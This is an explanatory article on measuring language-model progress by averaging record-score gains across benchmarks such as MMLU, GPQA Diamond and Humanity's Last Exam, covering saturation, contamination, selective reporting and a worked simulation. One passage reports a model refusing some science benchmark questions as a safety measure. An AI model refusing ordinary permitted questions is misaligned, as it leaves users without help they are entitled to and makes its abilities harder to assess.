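# Measuring the pace of language-model progress by averaging gains across benchmarks

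## Leaderboards, record scores and the idea of one number for progress

An index of language-model progress is a single number that combines the best scores models have reached on many tests. Researchers and forecasters compute such indices to judge whether language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) are improving steadily, stalling or speeding up. As with a consumer price index, somebody has to choose which items to include and how much each one counts, and items drop out over the years.

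### Benchmarks, leaderboards and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, including law, medicine and chemistry. One high-school mathematics question reads "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76; subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which leaves out one of the endpoints. A model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Random guessing scores about 25%.

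A leaderboard is a public table of models' scores on a benchmark. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, had an influential leaderboard. A team ran its system on the test questions and uploaded its answers to a website, which scored them and ranked the system by its average over the nine tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*). The organisers kept the correct answers for some tasks private so that nobody could train a system on them.

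The record score, also called the state of the art, is the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date. On GLUE, a system built on an early text-learning method called ELMo scored 66.5, OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the record had reached 88.4 by early July 2019. A record cannot fall, because a weaker new model does not change it. It therefore tracks the frontier, the most capable models available at a given date, and does not show how the typical model performs.

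Individual papers are a poor guide to the record score on a benchmark, because their authors choose which earlier results to compare with their own. *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, a post that introduced a public list of records for common language tasks, reports that ten papers submitted to one 2018 conference used the same text collection but cited very different results as the previous best.

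### The main language benchmarks since 2018

The GLUE benchmark appeared in April 2018. Its tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. By July 2019 the record score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert humans, and the organisers concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress.

SuperGLUE, the replacement for GLUE, came out in May 2019 with eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. The best system Wang and colleagues initially tested scored 71.5, against an estimated 89.8 for humans, and they expected the gap to be hard to close. It closed in about a year, and in September 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues described performance on SuperGLUE as essentially human-level.

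*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* introduced MMLU as a harder test, covering subjects that people have to study. The best model tested scored 48.9%, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%. The paper estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by guesswork because many of the underlying exams publish no results. According to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that lists benchmarks by age, frontier models had passed 90% on MMLU by 2024.

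GPQA followed in November 2023. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original results: skilled non-experts with web access and over half an hour per question got 34%, experts in the field 65%, and the model GPT-4 39%. Most leaderboards use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. By May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, called GPQA "clearly saturated". On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which the testing company no longer runs for new models, the top two scores on 1 September 2026 were 95.45% and 95.20%. The gap between them amounts to half a question. (Neither score is comparable with the experts'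 65%, because Diamond keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly.)

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the HLE benchmark in January 2025, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Phan and colleagues tested each candidate question on frontier models and rejected those the models could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch, from 2.7% to 13.4%. Unlike the designers of SuperGLUE, they expected scores to rise fast and thought 50% plausible by the end of 2025. The record was 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 55.5% on its version, which leaves out the questions with images, so there was still room for improvement.

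### Why forecasters want one number

GLUE was useful for about fifteen months, SuperGLUE for about a year, MMLU for roughly four years and GPQA for two and a half. Older tests lasted far longer. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, computers took more than 15 years to pass human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls. To extend a trend five years ahead, a forecaster needs more years of past scores than any recent benchmark can supply.

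Epoch AI explains that a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of the scale. A bad model and a terrible model both score 0%, and a very good model and an even better one both score close to 100%. At the current rate of improvement, models do not stay in the middle for long.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. This happens near the ceiling, the highest score possible in practice, which is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. The ceiling differs from the human score, since models can score above humans and still differ from one another.

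Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

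The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, treating it as 100 questions gives an index of about 0.8, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 10,000 gives an index of practically zero. When they switched to the full count, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, though the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but "nearly half" is a rough figure.

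If each benchmark covers only a few years, the obvious remedy is to combine many of them, so that new ones take over as models approach the maximum score on old ones. Combining also reduces the effect of any one test's quirks and gives people outside the field a single figure they can understand at a glance. But an average hides detail. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was an average over subjects that ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, about the score expected from guessing.

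Readers may also read too much into the combined figure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to use GLUE and SuperGLUE as general measures of progress in language understanding, although each was a collection of particular tasks in English.

### The average yearly gain

The simplest index is the average yearly gain: the rise in record scores over one year, averaged over a set of benchmarks. As a formula,

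$$G_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_{i,t} - s_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of benchmarks, *s*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the record score on benchmark *i* at the end of year *t*, and *G*<sub>*t*</sub> is the gain for that year. Suppose that three benchmarks have records of 40, 70 and 88 at the end of one year and 52, 76 and 90 at the end of the next. The gains are 12, 6 and 2 points, and their average is 6.7.

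The average used here counts every benchmark equally, as the GLUE and SuperGLUE averages do with every task. Wang and colleagues said they did this for SuperGLUE because they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently.

By this measure, progress is steady if the gain is about the same every year. With yearly gains of 6, 6 and 6 points, for example, scores keep climbing but progress is steady. Progress is accelerating if the gain grows, say from 6 to 8 to 11, and has stalled if the gain is close to zero. A series like 6, 4, 3 is a slowdown, which people often confuse with a stall. The gain cannot go below zero while the set of benchmarks stays the same, because record scores do not fall.

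A gain near zero is ambiguous, however, because benchmark scores have a ceiling. In the example above, the benchmark at 90 can add at most 10 more points, no matter how good the models become. With a fixed set of benchmarks, the average yearly gain must therefore eventually shrink to zero. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" when the top models' scores are bunched together near the ceiling and "stagnated" when they are bunched together lower down. Only stagnation suggests that the models have stopped improving, and even then the cause may be a noisy or badly built test.

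### Scores, ability and usefulness

Each of these claims can be true without the others: record scores are rising, models are becoming more able, and models are becoming more useful. It is easy to infer the second from the first, and then the third from the second.

Ability here means how well a model handles a kind of problem in general, including problems that are not in any test. Scores can rise even if ability does not. Developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, which an article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares to cramming for an exam. Test questions or their answers can also end up in a model's training data (contamination), and the model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

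Scores can also understate ability. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the testers passed refused questions to a second model and 55.56% when they counted refusals as failures, so the scoring decision changed the result by almost 38 points. Faulty grading can also lower scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

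A model's usefulness depends on whether people can rely on its output in real work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on 50 professional tax assignments that require searching through client files and noticing issues the client may have missed. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts, at a time when the top scores on GPQA Diamond were around 95%. An attempt had to meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass, and a nearly complete tax return counted as a failure. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but an accountant might well apply the same standard. Phan and colleagues make a related point about their own benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They note that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

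An index built from record scores directly measures the rise in scores. It is evidence about ability only to the extent that gains on the chosen benchmarks carry over to other problems of the same kind. Showing that models have also become more useful requires different evidence.

### The steps in building an index

1. Collect dated record scores from leaderboards, papers and archives such as Papers with Code, and choose the panel, which is the set of benchmarks that enter the index in a given period.
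2. Compute the plain average yearly gain.
3. Put the different scores on one scale. Five points gained near 50% and five points gained near 95% may be very different achievements.
4. Choose the weights, meaning the share that each benchmark has in the index.
5. Link the yearly gains together when saturated benchmarks leave the panel and new ones replace them.
6. As an alternative to averaging gains, estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, which is the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
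7. Test whether the pace has changed by more than chance and measurement error would explain.
8. Compare the result with evidence from outside benchmark averages before drawing conclusions about the years since 2019.

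## Collecting the records and choosing the tasks

Computing an average yearly gain requires a dated list of record scores, and no complete list exists. Researchers have kept public collections since 2018, Epoch AI has run a database since 2024, and developers publish scores with most new models. These sources cover different years and tasks, so the choice of source largely determines which benchmarks can be included.

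### Where the records come from

NLP-progress, the public list of language-task records, has 39 headings for English, from speech recognition to summarisation, and a few for other languages. Anyone can propose an edit. Its guidelines, in *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, give priority to results from published papers, with exceptions for influential preprints, so commercial models whose scores appear only in company reports are less likely to be listed. The site also has no heading for mathematics or programming, two of the main things developers now test. It links to maintained leaderboards where they exist, and the builder has to collect those scores separately.

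Papers with Code was far larger. It linked papers to their code and ranked their results by task and dataset. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, called it the largest central repository of AI benchmark results. Meta, which owned the site, retired it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, which runs a competing service, dates the closure to around the 24th or 25th in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. The address then redirected to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody maintained the leaderboards any more.

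The data survive in at least three places. The site's own files are still on GitHub. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a copy in five datasets, one of which contains the tables of scores. Hugging Face dates these files to the end of July. Ott and colleagues deposited a cleaned version of a July 2022 export in a research archive. None of the three receives new results, so an index that relies on them cannot extend past 2025.

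Papers with Code has also been revived under the same name at a slightly different address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 results a week after the launch in May 2026. Posting as nielz_r, he explained in *Reviving Papers with Code* that AI agents extract the scores and that he checks them himself. So far he had covered only high-impact papers that he knew held a record. The new site may become a good source for current records, but it does not fill the gaps in the old ones.

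Epoch AI launched its database in November 2024 and rebuilt it three months later (Epoch AI, *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). The database combines results from Epoch AI's own tests with scores from other sources. In its own tests, Epoch AI uses consistent settings across models and repeats most runs, 16 times for GPQA Diamond. It cannot test models that companies did not release, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher.

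Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used in its index of model ability. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own scores for the other 14, which include MMLU, SuperGLUE and most of the other older benchmarks. Epoch leaves out every model released before 2023 because there are too few scores. Scores for 2019 to 2022 therefore have to come from Papers with Code or the developers.

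Scores often appear first in developers' reports. For the saturation study described earlier, Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 such reports from January 2022 to November 2025 and found 190 different benchmarks in them. The reports contain very recent results from the strongest models, but each developer chooses which benchmarks to include, and the list can change from one model to the next.

### What Papers with Code contained

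Ott and colleagues give the most detailed account of working with such a collection. They converted the July 2022 export into a structured database, sorted the tasks into a hierarchy by hand and extracted record scores going back to 2008. They also had to establish whether higher or lower was better for each metric, since accuracy should rise but an error rate should fall. This was clear for 662 metrics, but the leaderboards contradicted one another on 87, which the researchers settled by hand. They then inverted the metrics on which lower is better.

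Of the 3,765 benchmarks that remained, 1,318 tested language and 2,447 tested computer vision. Only 661 of the language benchmarks, or 50%, had results at three or more dates. Measuring a gain requires results from at least two dates, and measuring a trend in gains requires at least three. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together.

To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

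$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the new record, *R*<sub>*i*−1</sub> the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the last. If the records on a benchmark are 60, 70, 72 and 80, the shares are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The shares always add up to 1, whether the benchmark rose by 20 points or by 2, so the measure shows when progress on a benchmark happened but not how much there was.

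By this measure, gains on language tasks were modest until 2018, and large gains were somewhat concentrated around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language models improved sharply in those years while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks across different kinds of task had no new record, or no new results at all. Fewer new benchmarks appeared in 2020, and they mostly tested inference and reasoning.

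Ott and colleagues also sorted record curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. Of 1,079 curves from language and vision together, 460 rose more or less continuously, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while before rising sharply. A curve can be flat because models stopped improving, because scores reached the benchmark's ceiling, or because researchers lost interest in the benchmark, and they could not tell these causes apart in the data. The 378 flattened curves are therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in AI, but good evidence that a panel of benchmarks needs updating if it is used for ten years.

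To estimate how many records Papers with Code missed, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and checked a sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers with Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only fourteen papers, sampling error alone could put the share anywhere from about 20% to 55%, but even at 55%, many records would be missing. When a record is missing, the curve stays too low until the next one arrives, and the builder credits the gain to the wrong year.

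### Which benchmarks exist and which stay in use

Records and benchmarks are mostly not missing at random, so their absence causes a bias called a selection effect. Records missing at random would do limited harm.

A bias in reported scores distorts the average yearly gain only if the bias changes over time. Suppose the true records in two consecutive years are 50 and 60. If reported scores are always 5 points too high, the reported records are 55 and 65, and the gain is still 10. If the inflation instead grows from 2 points to 5, the reported records are 52 and 65, and the gain is 13. Anyone building such an average therefore has to check whether each selection effect gets stronger or weaker over time.

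People usually create a benchmark because current models do badly on the task. This raises early gains, partly because scores have plenty of room to rise and partly by chance. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions and guesses a quarter of them correctly. If the benchmark's creators discard those questions, the model scores 0% on the rest. A second model that knows just as little will get 25% by guessing, and the index will show a gain of 25 points with no change in ability. The effect is smaller in real cases because models do not guess at everything, but the filtering of questions in Humanity's Last Exam could have the same effect.

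Researchers also abandon benchmarks once models have solved them, and the effect on the index depends on whether its builder removes or keeps them. In the earlier example, three benchmarks gained 12, 6 and 2 points, an average of 6.7. Removing the one that gained 2 points, which had reached 90, raises the average to 9, although the models haven't changed. If the builder keeps an abandoned benchmark, its record stops rising because nobody tests new models on it, and this lowers the average.

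Researchers also tend to report only improvements, and Ott and colleagues note that the acceptance of papers still depends heavily on beating the record. Unpublished failures do not change the record, but they make it hard to tell a benchmark on which researchers tried and failed from one that nobody tried. Anyone who averages only over benchmarks with new records will overstate progress. If four benchmarks out of ten gain 5 points each and the others gain nothing, the average gain is 2 points, but averaging only the four that improved gives 5. Errors also bias the record upward, since a mistaken score that is too high becomes the record and stays there until a better model passes it.

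### Which scores developers publish

*GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers tend to publish a model's scores on the benchmarks where it does well and leave out the rest. The omitted scores are unlikely to be records, and many would have been gains near zero. Treating them as missing data again pushes the average up.

They can also choose favourable conditions for the scores they do publish. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This practice is more misleading in a comparison of models than in a list of records, where each benchmark has its own record holder. But if every record belongs to a version that suited that test, the list doesn't describe any model that people can use.

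Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. The 10-point gap is larger than the gain many benchmarks show in a year. Epoch attributes it to test settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often do not report them.

The broader test, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. If developers were tuning for certain benchmarks or reporting selectively, models should look better on the nine. The test found no statistically significant evidence of this. With only 19 benchmarks, it could easily miss a bias of a few points, so the result is mainly evidence against a very large effect. Selective reporting probably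 raises the level of the records somewhat, and there is no good measurement of whether it has grown.

### Testing many versions and showing the best

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, some of that score is luck. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Picking the highest of several ratings inflates the result there too, even though the site doesn't use a fixed set of questions.

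Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten over the three months they observed, and academic laboratories had none. To see what such testing could be worth, they simulated a family of models with varying ability. In their main text, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which does not fit.)

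LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

Most of the difference between 50 and 11 comes from a single assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best one is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. A boost of 50 points from 20 versions therefore requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a boost of 11 from 50 versions requires about 5. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical models, whose scores differ only by luck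 in the votes, while Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality.

LMArena's figure is the closer measure of the bias in an index of records. A developer who finds and releases a version that really is better has made progress, at least on what the test measures, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is false. On Chatbot Arena, new votes gradually correct the lucky part, but on a benchmark with fixed questions nobody has to run the winner again, so the luck can stay in the record.

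Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a developer who can choose between the two scores will still publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Versions of one model usually resemble each other, which reduces the effect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically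 reliable, even before allowing for hidden versions. A new record that beats the old one by a fraction of a point may well not reflect a real improvement.

All this raises the records, but it should affect yearly gains less, because the benefit of extra versions shrinks quickly. Going from ten independent versions to 50 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations, or between 3 and 4 Arena points given LMArena's implied spread. The effect on gains would be larger in the year when developers first began to test many versions.

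### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can raise a score even without luck, and a mild form of it is training a model on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much Chatbot Arena data they had seen. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copy without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The same two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the improvement did not carry over. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the ArenaHard comparisons. This limits what the experiment shows about the site's own ratings, but it is still a good example of a large gain on one test with none on another.

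Direct leakage is harder to measure, since outsiders rarely see the training data. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and reworded questions. A model with the necessary skill should do about equally well on both, so a higher score on the originals suggests memorisation. Rewording can also make questions harder for all models, so they subtracted the gap that an uncontaminated Llama 2 model showed.

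They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The standard form of leakage added 18.7 percentage points, and a single pass through the questions added 6.2. Legitimate training material added nothing measurable. The method failed on models that had trained on the reworded questions, and catching those models required newly written questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding the test questions to the training data raised a model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 10.8 points. Accidental leakage should usually add less than deliberate training on the test.

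Xiao and Cheng then looked at 47 publicly released models on four benchmarks. Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. After the correction, the median advantage on the original wording was zero. The largest was 16.4 points, for a Qwen model on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

That is reassuring for somebody choosing between models of the same period, but less so for somebody building an index. If all recent models have seen the questions, their ranking stays correct, but their lead over older models grows. Xiao and Cheng point out that newer models are also more exposed. In one set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. Their correction also removes any contamination that Llama 2 shares with the others. The bias is therefore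 probably upward, and strongest in the first few years after a benchmark's questions become public. Once nearly every new model has seen them, the inflation stops growing, so it no longer adds to the yearly gain.

### A rule for admitting benchmarks

No rule can remove all these biases, but a builder can at least choose one before looking at the trend. A reasonable rule counts gains on a benchmark only from the first frontier model released after its questions were final. It also requires results from at least three dates, and both scores in any yearly gain must come from the same tester or the same published settings.

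The entry date removes the false jump that occurs when authors filter questions against existing models, but it also discards the first months of a benchmark's useful life, which is often short. SuperGLUE was useful for about a year. If the next frontier model arrives three to six months after launch, the builder loses between a quarter and half of that period. Waiting a full year would have excluded SuperGLUE almost completely.

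Requiring results on three dates would have cut the language benchmarks in Papers with Code from 1,318 to 661. Stricter rules exclude a much larger share. The curves with at least five entries over a year came from just 654 of all 3,765 benchmarks. The count should include every result, even those that set no record, because requiring three *records* would exclude benchmarks on which models were stuck and so bias the gain upward. The three-date rule also excludes more of the newest benchmarks, which have not had time to collect results on three dates, so the panel has the fewest benchmarks in the latest year, usually the one readers care about most.

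For developers' reports, a similar safeguard can be to keep only benchmarks cited in a minimum number of reports. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the benchmarks from five reports published in 2026 and kept those cited in at least two. Akhtar and colleagues required five reports. This guards against one developer choosing a test because it is flattering, but it favours benchmarks that developers across the industry like to show.

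Comparable settings are the most expensive condition. Epoch itself runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its index, and neither MMLU nor SuperGLUE is among them. An index that goes back to 2019 cannot do without developers' scores. What the builder can avoid is mixing sources within one gain. Someone who took Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet one year and Epoch's 55% for the same model the next would record a loss of 10 points that never happened. (In a list of records the 65% would simply stay, and hide the next 10 points of real progress.)

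Since each condition removes so much, it makes sense to compute the index twice, once with the strict panel and once with everything available. If the two trends agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. If they disagree, the builder should publish both.

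## Computing the plain average yearly gain

Calculating the average yearly gain takes only subtraction and division, but the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Five language benchmarks show this: SuperGLUE, MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test from 2018 in which the model has to pick out the phrase in a Wikipedia passage that answers a question, or recognise that the passage contains no answer. Its score here is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

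### Five benchmarks from 2019 to 2026

The table shows the record score, in percent, on each benchmark at the end of each year. The 2026 column runs only to August for HLE and to 1 September for GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| SuperGLUE | 88.9 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
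| MMLU | – | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.2 | 90.0 | 92.3 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | – | – | – | – | 38.8 | 87.7 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| HLE | – | – | – | – | – | 8.8 | 38.8 | 55.5 |

Google's T5 held the SuperGLUE record for 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa, which led the leaderboard in the first week of January 2021, held the record for 2020. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists the 2022 records for SuperGLUE and MMLU. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0 in 2021, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3 in 2024.

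Two of the entries come from reported gains. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give 87.7% on GPQA for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts that year's gain at 48.9 points, so the earlier record was 38.8. The same edition gives 8.8% as the top score on HLE, which came out in January 2025 and which the table counts under 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 30 points over the following year, which makes 38.8 again. (The match is a coincidence.)

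Anyone averaging the gains must first decide when a benchmark stops counting. Here a benchmark is live from its first full year through the year for which the AI Index dropped it or described it as saturating. SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE therefore stay in the panel through 2022 and MMLU through 2024, while GPQA Diamond and HLE are still in it. The next table gives the average gain in percentage points for the two benchmarks that existed in 2019, for the live benchmarks, and for a panel that never drops a benchmark. The last row counts MMLU as unchanged after 2024.

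| Panel | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two from 2019 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live benchmarks | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
| Everything, never dropped | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Judging by the two benchmarks from 2019, progress was slow in 2020 and had stopped by 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. The live benchmarks suggest that progress accelerated rapidly up to 2024 and then slowed. An analyst could publish either row as "the average yearly gain on leading language benchmarks" without making an arithmetic error.

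The acceleration in the middle row is partly an artefact. The average nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023, from 5.2 to 14.8, but no benchmark sped up. MMLU gained 15.2 points in 2022 and 14.8 in 2023. The average rose because SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, whose scores were hardly rising, were no longer in the panel. In the bottom row, which still includes them, the average fell a little that year.

The 2024 peak depends on one newly added benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which gained 48.9 points. MMLU gained only 2.3 points that year because it had little room left. Without GPQA, 2024 would look like the slowest year since 2020. The GPQA gain also covers more than a year of model development. GPT-4, which set the 2023 record, came out in March 2023, and OpenAI announced o3 21 months later, in December 2024.

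The decline since 2024 is also hard to interpret. GPQA Diamond was already at 87.7%, with only 12.3 points left to gain, so it could not repeat its first-year gain. HLE gained 30 points in 2025 and 16.7 so far in 2026, but the 2026 score of 55.5% comes from Artificial Analysis's text-only version. Using the 48.4% that Live Science reported in February would reduce the 2026 HLE gain to 9.6 points and the 2026 average to 5.7. The GPQA scores for 2025 and 2026 come from different testers, Google and Vals AI, and differences in test settings can easily shift a score by more than the 1.7-point gain between them.

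Settings affect the older figures too. Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU when it sampled 32 answers to each question. With the usual method, which shows the model five worked examples first, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Using 86.4% as the 2023 record would lower that year's MMLU gain to 11.2 points and raise the next year's to 5.9. None of this would close the gap between the top two rows, which is over 14 points in 2023 and over 25 in 2024.

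### Steady progress on three artificial tests

With real models, nobody knows how fast ability truly grew, so it is hard to say which row is closer to the truth. An artificial example removes that problem. Suppose that a model's ability is a number that starts at 110 and rises by exactly 10 every year. Three tests have difficulties of 120, 140 and 160, and the score on each follows an S-shaped curve borrowed from educational testing:

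$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1(a - d)}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the test's difficulty. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is 10 points higher, and 95% when it is 30 points higher. In the table, scores are percentages and gains are percentage points.

| Year | Ability | Score, difficulty 120 | Score, difficulty 140 | Score, difficulty 160 | Gain on the easiest test | Average gain on all three |
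|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 26.9 | 4.7 | 0.7 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 23.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 130 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 4.7 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 140 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 160 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 170 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 180 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 0.4 | 6.1 |

Ability rose by 10 every year, but the easiest test alone would show a sharp slowdown in year 4 and a stall by year 6. The average of all three tests would show acceleration until year 3 and a slowdown from year 5. Averaging therefore delays the false slowdown but adds a false acceleration at the start.

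The cause is the slope of the curve. A small rise in ability, Δ*a*, raises the score by about

$$\Delta s \approx 0.1 \, s(1 - s) \, \Delta a$$

The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at a score of 50%, where one point of ability adds 2.5 percentage points. The same improvement adds 0.9 points at 90% and only 0.1 at 99%. The curve is just as flat at the bottom. In year 1 the hardest test gained 1.1 points, the same as the easiest test in year 6.

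In the same example, suppose the builder drops the easiest test after year 4, when its score is 95.3%. The average gain in year 5 is then 19.0 points instead of 13.7, and the index shows acceleration from the previous year's 15.1. If the builder also adds a new test with a difficulty of 180, the average gain is 15.1 points in years 5 and 6, the same as in years 3 and 4. So replacing tests can keep a plain average steady when progress is steady, but only if each new test is harder than the last by the right amount and arrives at the right time. Nobody coordinates real benchmarks this way. GPQA arrived three years after MMLU, and HLE only 14 months after GPQA.

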